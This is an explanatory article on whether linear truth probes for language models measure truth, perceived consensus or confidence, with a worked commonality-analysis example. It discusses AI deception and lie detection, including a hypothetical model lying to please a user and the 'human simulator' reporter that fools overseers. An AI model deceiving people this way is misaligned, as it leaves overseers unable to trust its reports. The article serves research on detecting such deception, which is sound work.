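# Separating truth from perceived consensus and confidence in lie-detection probes

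## What truth probes are and why it is unclear what they measure

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to score whether the statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's own words are weak evidence. Models produce falsehoods by mistake, and also on questions they answer correctly in other settings. A probe that reliably tracked truth inside the model could work as a lie detector. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors, two of them probes, across 31 models and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

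It is unclear what a truth probe's score measures. The true statements that researchers can collect and label are mostly ones that people widely believe, and models also tend to assign them high confidence. A probe that separates these statements from obvious falsehoods may therefore be detecting whether a claim is true, how widely it is believed, or how confident the model is in it. One way to estimate how much of the variation in a probe's score is attributable to truth is commonality analysis, a regression technique that splits the variance explained by several predictors into the part each explains alone and the parts they share.

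### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how each list passes through a series of computations called layers, after which the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. Information moves only forward through the text. In "The earth is round", the activations at "The" contain no information about the rest of the sentence, while those at "round" can include information from all of it, so researchers usually read the activations at the last word or the full stop.

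Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a reading and leaves the network unchanged. For a statement with activations h₁ to h_d, a linear probe computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the only quantities that fitting adjusts. The result s is the probe score. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1.

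Fitting needs a list of statements with truth labels from an outside source: y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one. The logistic loss for one statement is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, say 2 and −1, and a probe has weights 0.8 and 0.3 and constant −0.2. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which gives p = 0.75. If the statement is true, the loss is 0.29; if it is false, the loss is 1.39. Fitting changes the weights step by step to reduce the average loss. Each statement changes the weights in proportion to (y − p) times its activations, so the statements with the worst scores have the most influence. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

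Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, instead subtract the average activations of false statements from the average activations of true ones and use the difference as the weights. In both methods, the label y is the only source of information about truth. The number p is the probe's estimate of that label, though it can be mistaken for a degree of belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing probes do not reliably measure the model's own certainty.

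Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true statements that a probe marks as true against the share of false statements that it wrongly marks as true, as the cut-off score changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, −0.5 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy depends on the cut-off (five of six correct with a cut-off at 0, four of six at 1), but AUROC does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones, and a probe with an AUROC of 0 would separate the two groups perfectly if its sign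 were flipped. AUROC does not show which property of the statements produced the ranking.

### False statements, lies and deception

Detecting lies is harder than sorting true statements from false ones, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a liar tells another person something that the liar believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Someone who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta lies to his interrogators when he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he believes this is false, even though the comrade happens to be there.

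As a stand-in for what a language model believes, researchers usually use "model belief", the answer the model gives consistently when asked neutrally, with no incentive to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks this by sampling five answers to each question, and discards the questions on which the model's default answer is wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply in its lie-detection data as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Both rules sensibly restrict the test to things the model demonstrably gets right, but they also make every lie a false statement. The data therefore contain no lies that happen to be true, like Ibbieta's, and a detector of plain falsehood would catch every lie in them.

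Deception is broader still, because a speaker can create a false belief with a true sentence. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of the American court case of Mr Bronston. An examiner asked him whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it led the examiner to rule out personal accounts, which he had also had. In Berger's tests, truth probes fitted on bare statements flagged 79 to 84 percent of lies but only 47 to 57 percent of misleading answers that were not false.

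Safety researchers mostly worry about strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest errors, hallucinations and known falsehoods without deceptive intent. Some researchers train deception probes directly on examples of honest and dishonest answers. Others use truth probes to look for deception indirectly, by comparing what a model says with what its activations indicate is true. This method works only if the probes measure truth.

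### Four statements about the brain

In *Dispelling the Myth*, Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) asked visitors to a citizen-science website to mark 32 statements about the brain and learning as true or false. The percentages below come from their general-public group, 3,045 American adults with at least some college education. The last three columns give the score each statement would get from a probe that tracked only one property.

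| Statement | Truth label | People who marked it true | Probe follows truth | Probe follows perceived consensus | Probe follows confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We use our brains 24 hours a day | True | 94% | High | High | High |
| When we sleep, the brain shuts down | False | 1% | Low | Low | Low |
| People learn better in their preferred learning style | False | 93% | Low | High | Depends on the model |
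| Boys have bigger brains than girls, on average | True | 32% | High | Low | Depends on the model |

Perceived consensus is the model's estimate of how widely a claim is believed, which a survey of people only approximates. Confidence is how strongly the model favours "true" over "false". Both need their own measures, but the pattern is visible without them. Most training sets consist mainly of statements like those in the first two rows. The popular myth and the surprising fact are the statements that could be used to distinguish truth from perceived consensus and confidence.

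Some algebra shows why the first two rows cannot distinguish truth from consensus or confidence. Suppose the activations carry truth (T), consensus (C) and confidence (M), each coded +1 or −1, so that a probe can form the score s = αT + βC + γM. In the first two rows T, C and M are always equal, so the score reduces to (α + β + γ)T and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A probe with α = 4 and the other weights at zero gives the true statement a p of 0.98 and the false one 0.02. A probe with only β = 4 gives the same values, as does any mixture of weights that adds up to 4, so all of these probes have the same loss, the same accuracy and a perfect AUROC. They differ on the learning-styles myth, where the pure truth probe scores −4 and the pure consensus probe scores +4.

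Collecting ten thousand more statements of the first two kinds would not solve the problem. Statisticians call this problem aliasing, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a version in which fitting on examples of compliance cannot separate truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe. Real training sets usually include a few myths, but a handful of exceptions among thousands of ordinary statements adds little to the average loss, and so does little to steer the fit toward truth.

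### Where the worry came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, described this problem before most truth probes existed. It uses a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans end with the diamond gone and a tampered camera showing it still in place. A predictor that forecasts the faked footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering, so the designers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it only on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

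Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The person is right in every training case, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss. Their answers differ when the footage would fool a person, which is the situation the reporter was meant for. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear which of the two training would find. They were looking for cases that could break a training method, however unlikely, so their argument shows that a human simulator is possible but doesn't estimate how often one would arise. A truth probe that follows perceived consensus would resemble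 a crude human simulator, with general opinion in place of one observer's view.

Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), tested this worry on actual probes in *Still no lie detector for language models*, which first circulated in 2023. They rebuilt an earlier method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural-network probes on some 6,000 statements on topics such as animals, cities and companies. The rebuilt probes did well on statements of the same form, but on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six results were worse than chance. Adding negated examples to the training data helped surprisingly little. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth only in statements without negation.

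The problem with negation is easy to fix, but the argument that Levinstein and Herrmann built on the experiment is harder to answer. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of their paper, sets it out. A probe learns to predict labels, and labels match truth only where the researcher has labelled correctly, so the data must be limited to settled, unambiguous claims. This excludes claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But on settled claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, being accepted by the scientific community, or being believed by some particular person. Better data can rule out some of these. Ruling out all of them would require statements so contentious that the researcher could no longer label them reliably, and once labels contain errors, a property like "commonly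 believed" may fit them better than truth does.

This last step is stronger for some properties than for others. Popular opinion and truth do differ in usable data. For example, researchers can defend their label for the learning-styles myth, even though 93 percent of the public group got it wrong. This example can't separate truth from expert opinion, though, because the label came from experts.

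Training a probe without labels does not solve this problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. Truth meets this condition, but so does "true and commonly believed", because the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. The same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on simple statements and their negations and got accuracies between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible value.

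Marks and Tegmark answered much of the experimental criticism. They trained probes on statements together with their opposites, and in the larger models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations with over 95 percent accuracy. They did not claim to have answered the conceptual criticism, and the first limitation they list is that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Later papers have mostly conceded this too. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

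There is some reason to expect models to represent truth itself. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false alongside false. The model learned to separate the two linearly, because distinguishing true text from false improved its predictions. But this mechanism does not obviously favour truth over popularity. Pages that repeat one popular myth presumably tend to repeat others, so representing popularity could also improve a model's predictions.

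### What a mistaken reading would cost

Suppose a model rejects the learning-styles claim when asked neutrally but endorses it to please a teacher. A probe that tracks truth would give the endorsement a low score and expose the lie, while one that tracks perceived consensus would give it a high score and miss the lie. The consensus probe would also flag the model for honestly reporting that boys' brains are larger on average. A probe that tracks confidence would give high scores to confident errors and lower scores to correct answers the model is unsure about.

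Ordinary testing can fail to reveal whether a probe measures truth or something correlated with it, such as consensus. Suppose the common opinion is right about 950 of 1,000 test statements and wrong about the other 50, which are popular myths or surprising facts. A probe that tracks only consensus would still be 95 percent accurate. Its errors would all be on those 50 statements, where a user who shares the common opinion would see no reason to question the probe's score.

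## Measuring truth, perceived consensus and confidence

Commonality analysis needs a table with one row per statement and one column per quantity. "Truth", "consensus" and "confidence" can each refer to more than one quantity, so a researcher must choose among them before running any regression. The table below lists the candidates for one statement, the learning-styles myth. The truth label and the survey figure come from the previous section. The other entries describe an imaginary model that classifies the myth as false but predicts that most people accept it.

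| Quantity | How a researcher gets it | Entry for the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth label | Outside source | 0 (false) |
| Model belief | Neutral question, asked several times | 0 (rejects it every time) |
| Survey agreement | Poll of people | 0.93 |
| Perceived consensus | Model's estimate of the share of people who agree | 0.85 |
| Signed confidence | Model's probability for "true", rescaled to run from −1 to +1 | −0.80 |
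| Unsigned certainty | The same number without its sign | 0.80 |

### Truth labels and model belief

Truth is the easiest label to assign, but truth labels contain errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong. They overturned four of these scores for one model and three for the other, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. In one case, the benchmark credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Measured accuracy rose from 86 to 91 percent for the first model and from 88 to 92 percent for the second. Such labeling errors distort a partition by making confident correct answers look like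 confident errors, so truth and confidence appear less closely related than they are.

Measuring what a model believes takes more work. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) question a model about the same proposition with and without pressure to lie. Without pressure, they ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions about related details. A second language model converts each reply into a definite position on the proposition. The benchmark records that position as the model's belief if the replies agree, and records "no belief" if they conflict or the model doesn't know. Comparing the belief with the statement made under pressure measures honesty, and comparing it with the truth label measures accuracy. The team's hand labels for lying matched the automatic ones in 86.4 percent of 150 examples, so this column has errors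 too.

The "no belief" rule suits a benchmark of lying, because a model can't lie about a statement if it has no belief about it. The rule is less suitable for a partition, because discarding inconsistent answers removes the statements the model is unsure about, and with them much of the variation in confidence. A researcher can avoid this by recording the share of neutral replies that accept the statement, say 7 out of 10, instead of a yes or a no.

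The probe's purpose determines which of the two columns should stand for truth. Fact-checking requires the truth label, while lie detection requires model belief. The two columns are identical if the data include only things the model gets right.

### What a truth probe followed when models retracted answers

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) applied truth probes to models' own errors. They asked models, for example, to name a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it names a different city when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to such verification questions contradicted it, and a correct answer only if the replies confirmed it. They then let the model continue after its answer and recorded whether it retracted, meaning it acknowledged the mistake unprompted.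 The three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers.

Yang and Jia trained the probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets, with no examples of retraction. On the new answers, the probe scores predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The same was true for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although the prediction was somewhat weaker.

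An intervention supported this result. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in the training sets, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at the last token of a new answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70 percent of all answers, including many correct ones, while adding it brought retraction close to zero.

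Yang and Jia conclude that the probes read the model's "momentary belief" about its answer, which differs from model belief as measured by neutral questions. Their selection rule made the truth label and the neutral answer agree on every example, so a probe that predicted correctness poorly also predicted the neutral answer poorly. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating a truth probe as a measure of either truth or model belief. "Momentary belief" is only one interpretation of what the probe followed. A direction that encodes how committed the model is to the answer it has just written would presumably produce the same pattern, and the intervention can't distinguish the two.

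General uncertainty does not seem to explain the retractions. Yang and Jia tried to predict one Llama model's retractions from the spread of its token probabilities, how rarely an answer recurred in five samples, and the overall variety of those samples. The AUROCs were 0.518, 0.533 and 0.505, all close to chance.

### What people believe and what a model takes them to believe

A researcher could record consensus as the share of survey respondents who accept a claim, the model's estimate of that share, or the belief of one particular user or persona. Perceived consensus means the model's estimate, since public opinion can influence the activations only through what the model has learned about it. Survey data are still useful for checking the estimate's accuracy.

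The largest relevant data set comes from *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). For it, 2,046 Americans rated 4,407 short statements, with about 23 ratings per statement. The raters, and later 35 language models, answered two questions: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?" The models got each question in a separate chat so that one answer could not influence the other.

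The second question is the natural starting point for measuring perceived consensus, and a model can answer it differently from the first. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the aphorism "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's two answers differed on only about 10 percent of statements, mostly aphorisms. At that rate, the answers would differ on some 440 statements in the whole collection, many of them sayings with no clear truth label.

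Popular myths have clear truth labels, and human and model answers about them differ widely. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports belief rates of 63 percent for junior psychology students and 51 percent for senior ones, against 24 percent for GPT-4o, 22 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 8 percent for a Llama 4 model. A model's own answers are therefore a poor substitute for human opinion, so a researcher has to ask the model explicitly what other people believe.

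Nguyen and colleagues took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to 1. Where a model's provider hid the probabilities, they repeated the question and counted the answers. For the question "would most people agree?", this method gives the probability that a majority agrees, not the size of the majority. A model that is sure 55 percent of people accept a claim should answer "yes" with a probability near 1, as it should for a claim that everyone accepts. It is better to ask for a share, such as "Out of 100 American adults, how many would say this statement is true?" The question should also name the population, because the original left "other people" undefined.

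Another trap is to use the probability of "yes" to the first question, "do you agree?", as a measure of consensus. Nguyen and colleagues do this when they treat a model as a simulated population, so that a 90 percent probability of agreeing means 90 percent of people agree. They acknowledge that this assumes the model's confidence matches the frequency of human belief. That is a reasonable assumption to test for their purpose, but in a partition this measure would put the same number in the consensus and confidence columns, which would guarantee that they overlap.

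Their consensus score also omits the direction of opinion. If a share d of people agree with a statement, the score is c = 2 × |d − 0.5|, which measures how united people are. When 19 of 22 people agree, d is 0.86 and c is 0.73, the same c as when 19 of 22 disagree. To test whether a probe gives high scores to popular claims and low scores to unpopular ones, the column has to contain d itself, or the model's estimate of d.

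A particular user's belief is a separate quantity. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) gives a model a person's demographic background and some of their known beliefs, and asks whether that person would agree with a new proposition. On political propositions, accuracy rose from 50.1 percent without this information to 58.5 percent with both kinds. Models can also confuse a user's belief with the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) gave 15 models prompts of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the answer is always yes. When p was false, the models confirmed the belief only 54.4 percent of the time, against 80.7 percent when the believer was a third person such as James. Newer models may do better, but the prompts show how to separate three questions: "Is p true?", "Does this user believe p?" and "How many people believe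 p?" A probe that follows the user's belief would detect something like flattery, and a column recording general opinion could miss this.

### Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence

Researchers measure confidence in three main ways. The first uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Suppose a model is asked "Is this statement true or false?" and gives "true" a probability of 0.54 and "false" 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two so they sum to 1 gives "true" a probability of 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. For longer answers, researchers usually average the log probabilities of the tokens, so that answers don't score lower just for being long. The second method samples several answers and counts how many agree. The third asks the model to state its confidence, often as a number from 0 to 100.

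Methods of measuring a model's confidence often disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with two points deducted for a wrong answer. They had decided in advance that correlations of at least 0.60 would show that the formats measured the same thing. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 27 percent of those questions in the answer-or-pass format.

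Other studies also found problems with stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. If nearly every confidence score is 95, there is almost no variance to partition. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on a hard ten-choice test. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little to no correlation between the two in machine translation.

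In stronger models, stated confidence may separate right from wrong answers better than agreement between samples does. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their small models. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of protocol can change whether stated or token confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

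For partitioning true-or-false statements, token probability is the best default measure where a researcher can get it, because it varies continuously and gives the same value each time, whereas three samples allow only four levels of agreement. Stated confidence is worth recording as a second measure, but averaging it with token probability would combine two quantities that may have little in common.

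### Signed confidence and unsigned certainty

Each of the three methods can produce both a signed confidence and an unsigned certainty. If p is the model's probability that a statement is true, signed confidence is 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Unsigned certainty is |2p − 1|, which runs from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain either way). If a model gives a myth a probability near 0, its signed confidence is near −1 and its certainty is near 1.

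Signed confidence nearly duplicates model belief, because its sign shows which answer the model favours. For example, if four statements have p equal to 0.97, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.03, the model accepts the first two and rejects the others, so belief, coded +1 or −1, is +1, +1, −1 and −1. Signed confidence is 0.94, 0.20, −0.20 and −0.94, which has a correlation of 0.84 with belief. Certainty is 0.94, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.94, which has a correlation of zero with belief. With more extreme probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, the correlation between signed confidence and belief rises to 0.999. Nguyen and colleagues found that many models do give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

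A regression that includes both model belief and signed confidence therefore includes the same quantity twice. Signed confidence can be used alongside truth labels, but this mostly compares truth with what the model believes. If model belief replaces the truth labels, the confidence variable should be unsigned certainty.

These two set-ups test for different problems. A probe that responds only to certainty would give high scores both to falsehoods the model firmly rejects and to truths it firmly accepts, so it would be useless as a truth probe on a balanced set of statements. A probe that tracks signed confidence, meaning how confident the model is that a statement is true rather than false, would appear to work very well except when the model is confidently wrong. The distinction between certainty and signed confidence matters when the model lies. It mostly disappears when the probe reads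 the model's own sincere answers, because the model normally gives the answer it favours, and being certain then means being confident that the answer is true.

### How closely confidence follows consensus

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) directly measure the link between confidence and human consensus. They wrote 100 questions with two options and no readily verifiable answer, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. Between 20 and 22 people answered each question. Seven models also chose an option and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers ranked the questions by human consensus and by stated confidence, then calculated how much of the variance in the consensus ranking was explained by the confidence ranking.

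| Model | Variance in human consensus explained by stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% |

For the two Claude models, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.56 and 0.49. The questions had no settled answers, so the models were not simply confident about facts that people agreed on. Truth evidently does not explain all of the overlap between confidence and consensus.

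The figures are a limited guide to a three-way partition. Consensus is the gap between the two camps divided by the number of respondents. Both this measure and the measure of certainty are unsigned, so the study shows that models are more certain where people are more united, regardless of which option the models or the people prefer. The study also used actual human agreement, not the models' estimates of it. The sample is small. If the questions are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the highest figure runs from 16 to 46 percent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the 100 questions came from only 22 topics.

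Agreement among samples can also be high when the answer is wrong. In the trivia experiment, Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. They call these errors shared misconceptions, but "shared" here refers to samples from one model. They did not test whether people make the same mistakes, so the results don't show how often such errors are also popular beliefs.

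### Estimating reliability by asking again

Every column contains noise, and noise in one predictor lets its rivals take credit for variance that belongs to it. A researcher therefore needs an estimate of each measure's reliability. The simplest method is to measure twice. Suppose each reading is a stable quantity Q plus fresh, independent noise E. Two readings have only Q in common, so the correlation between them is

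r = var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

which is the reliability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example: a model's confidence ratings for the same question-answer pairs correlated at 0.63 across two runs. On this reasoning, about 63 percent of the variance in a single rating is stable and 37 percent is noise. Squaring the correlation, which gives 0.40, would answer a different question, namely how well one noisy rating predicts another.

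Averaging repeated readings reduces noise. If a single reading has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k readings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.63, the average of three readings has a reliability of 0.84.

The same formula applies to surveys. Nguyen and colleagues split their human raters into random halves and used each half to score how widely people shared and recognised the majority view on each statement. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60, and the best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. The 0.60 is the reliability of scores from half the raters. For the full sample, the formula gives a reliability of 0.75, so a noise-free measure could correlate with the full sample's scores at about √0.75, or 0.87. The models were therefore further from human opinion than comparing 0.43 with 0.60 suggests.

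Repeating a question helps measure reliability only if the replies can vary. A model that always picks its most probable token will give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so it will appear perfectly reliable. Sampling replies at random reveals one source of noise, and changing the wording reveals another. When Meyer and colleagues reworded questions about the same fixed answers without changing their meaning, confidence changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 percent of answers. A sensible procedure is to write several wordings of the question for each quantity, put each to the model in a fresh session, and correlate the results across statements. This cannot catch an error that all the wordings share. If a model takes "most people" to mean "most people who write about this online", its estimates of consensus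 could be highly reliable but consistently wrong.

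## How commonality analysis divides explained variance

With one column each for truth, perceived consensus and confidence, a researcher can regress the probe score on all three. Dividing the explained variance among them is harder. If the researcher adds the predictors one at a time, the first gets credit for all the explained variance it shares with the others, so truth can look decisive or almost irrelevant depending on when it is added. Commonality analysis does not depend on order, because it separates the variance each predictor uniquely explains from the variance it shares with the others.

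The method comes from industrial statistics. Newton and Spurrell (1967), in *A Development of Multiple Regression for the Analysis of Routine Data*, called the separate parts of the explained variance "elements" and calculated them from a small number of regressions. They applied the method to two industrial studies in *Examples of the Use of Elements for Clarifying Regression Analyses* (1967). By 1969, Alexander Mood and a group led by George Mayeske had used it to study American schools, where family background and school quality are hard to separate. Seibold and McPhee introduced it to communication research in 1979. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, quote Seibold and McPhee's argument that researchers should show not only that predictors are related to an outcome, but also how much variance they explain singly and in every combination.

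Ecologists have a similar problem with correlated predictors, and Ray-Mukherjee, Nimon and colleagues (2014) recommended commonality analysis to them in *Using commonality analysis in multiple regressions*. Many ecologists know the method as variance partitioning. According to a statistics guide from the University of Alberta, people use the two names interchangeably, though some reserve "variance partitioning" for certain analyses with several outcomes.

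### Seven regressions and seven shares

Let T be the truth label, H the perceived consensus and C the signed confidence. C stood for consensus in the first section's algebra, but from here on it means confidence. The outcome is the probe score. Using truth as the outcome would address a different question, which the next section discusses.

Three predictors form seven combinations: each alone, three pairs, and all three together. The researcher fits one regression for each combination, using the same statements every time, and records its R-squared. R²(TH), for example, is the share of the variance in probe scores that a regression on truth and consensus explains. The researcher then adds and subtracts these seven values to divide the explained variance into seven shares.

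| Share | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unique to truth, U(T) | R²(THC) − R²(HC) |
| Unique to consensus, U(H) | R²(THC) − R²(TC) |
| Unique to confidence, U(C) | R²(THC) − R²(TH) |
| Common to truth and consensus, common(TH) | R²(TC) + R²(HC) − R²(C) − R²(THC) |
| Common to truth and confidence, common(TC) | R²(TH) + R²(HC) − R²(H) − R²(THC) |
| Common to consensus and confidence, common(HC) | R²(TH) + R²(TC) − R²(T) − R²(THC) |
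| Common to all three, common(THC) | R²(T) + R²(H) + R²(C) − R²(TH) − R²(TC) − R²(HC) + R²(THC) |

Truth's unique share, U(T), is the amount R-squared falls when the researcher removes truth from the full regression. It excludes any variance that consensus and confidence can also explain.

The formula for common(TH) follows from removing truth and consensus together. This leaves only confidence, so the loss is R²(THC) − R²(C). The loss includes what only truth explains, what only consensus explains, and what either of them could explain but confidence could not. Subtracting U(T) and U(H) leaves the last of these:

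common(TH) = [R²(THC) − R²(C)] − [R²(THC) − R²(HC)] − [R²(THC) − R²(TC)]

Simplifying this gives the formula in the table. The other two pairs work the same way, and common(THC) is R²(THC) minus the other six shares.

Misprints of these formulas are common in the literature, so copied versions need checking. Nimon, Lewis and colleagues corrected all three pair formulas for three predictors in an *Erratum* to their software paper, and corrected a sign in the table for four predictors in another *Erratum* (2010). *Commonality Analysis* (Capraro and Capraro, 2001) contains a three-way formula with two wrong terms, although the paper's results match the correct formula. Two checks catch most such mistakes. The seven shares must add up to R²(THC), and the four shares that involve truth must add up to R²(T).

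### A worked example

Suppose a probe's scores correlate at 0.7 with truth, 0.8 with perceived consensus and 0.6 with confidence. Among the predictors, perceived consensus correlates at 0.6 with both truth and confidence, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. These invented numbers follow the pattern one would expect from a training set of mostly well-known facts and obvious falsehoods.

With a single predictor, R-squared is the squared correlation, so R²(T) = 0.49, R²(H) = 0.64 and R²(C) = 0.36. For two predictors, Nalborczyk, in *Making sense of commonality analysis*, gives a formula that needs only the three correlations involved. For truth and consensus it is

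R²(TH) = (0.7² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.458 / 0.64 = 0.7156

The same formula gives R²(TC) = 0.5733 and R²(HC) = 0.6625.

For all three predictors, the researcher first finds the regression weights, here written t, h and c, by solving three equations:

t + 0.6h + 0.5c = 0.7

0.6t + h + 0.6c = 0.8

0.5t + 0.6h + c = 0.6

The solution is t = 0.318, h = 0.538 and c = 0.118. Multiplying each weight by its predictor's correlation with the score and summing the products gives R²(THC) = 0.7241, so the three predictors together explain about 72 percent of the variance in the probe's scores.

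| Share | Arithmetic | Value | Percent of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(T) | 0.7241 − 0.6625 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| U(H) | 0.7241 − 0.5733 | 0.151 | 20.8 |
| U(C) | 0.7241 − 0.7156 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| common(TH) | 0.5733 + 0.6625 − 0.36 − 0.7241 | 0.152 | 21.0 |
| common(TC) | 0.7156 + 0.6625 − 0.64 − 0.7241 | 0.014 | 1.9 |
| common(HC) | 0.7156 + 0.5733 − 0.49 − 0.7241 | 0.075 | 10.3 |
| common(THC) | 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.36 − 0.7156 − 0.5733 − 0.6625 + 0.7241 | 0.263 | 36.3 |

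Truth alone explains 0.49 of the variance, but only 0.062 of that is unique to truth. Consensus, confidence or both could explain the other 0.428 (87 percent) equally well. The 0.49 is therefore weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth than it looks. Consensus has the largest unique share, 0.151. Confidence alone explains 0.36 but adds almost nothing once the other two are in the regression.

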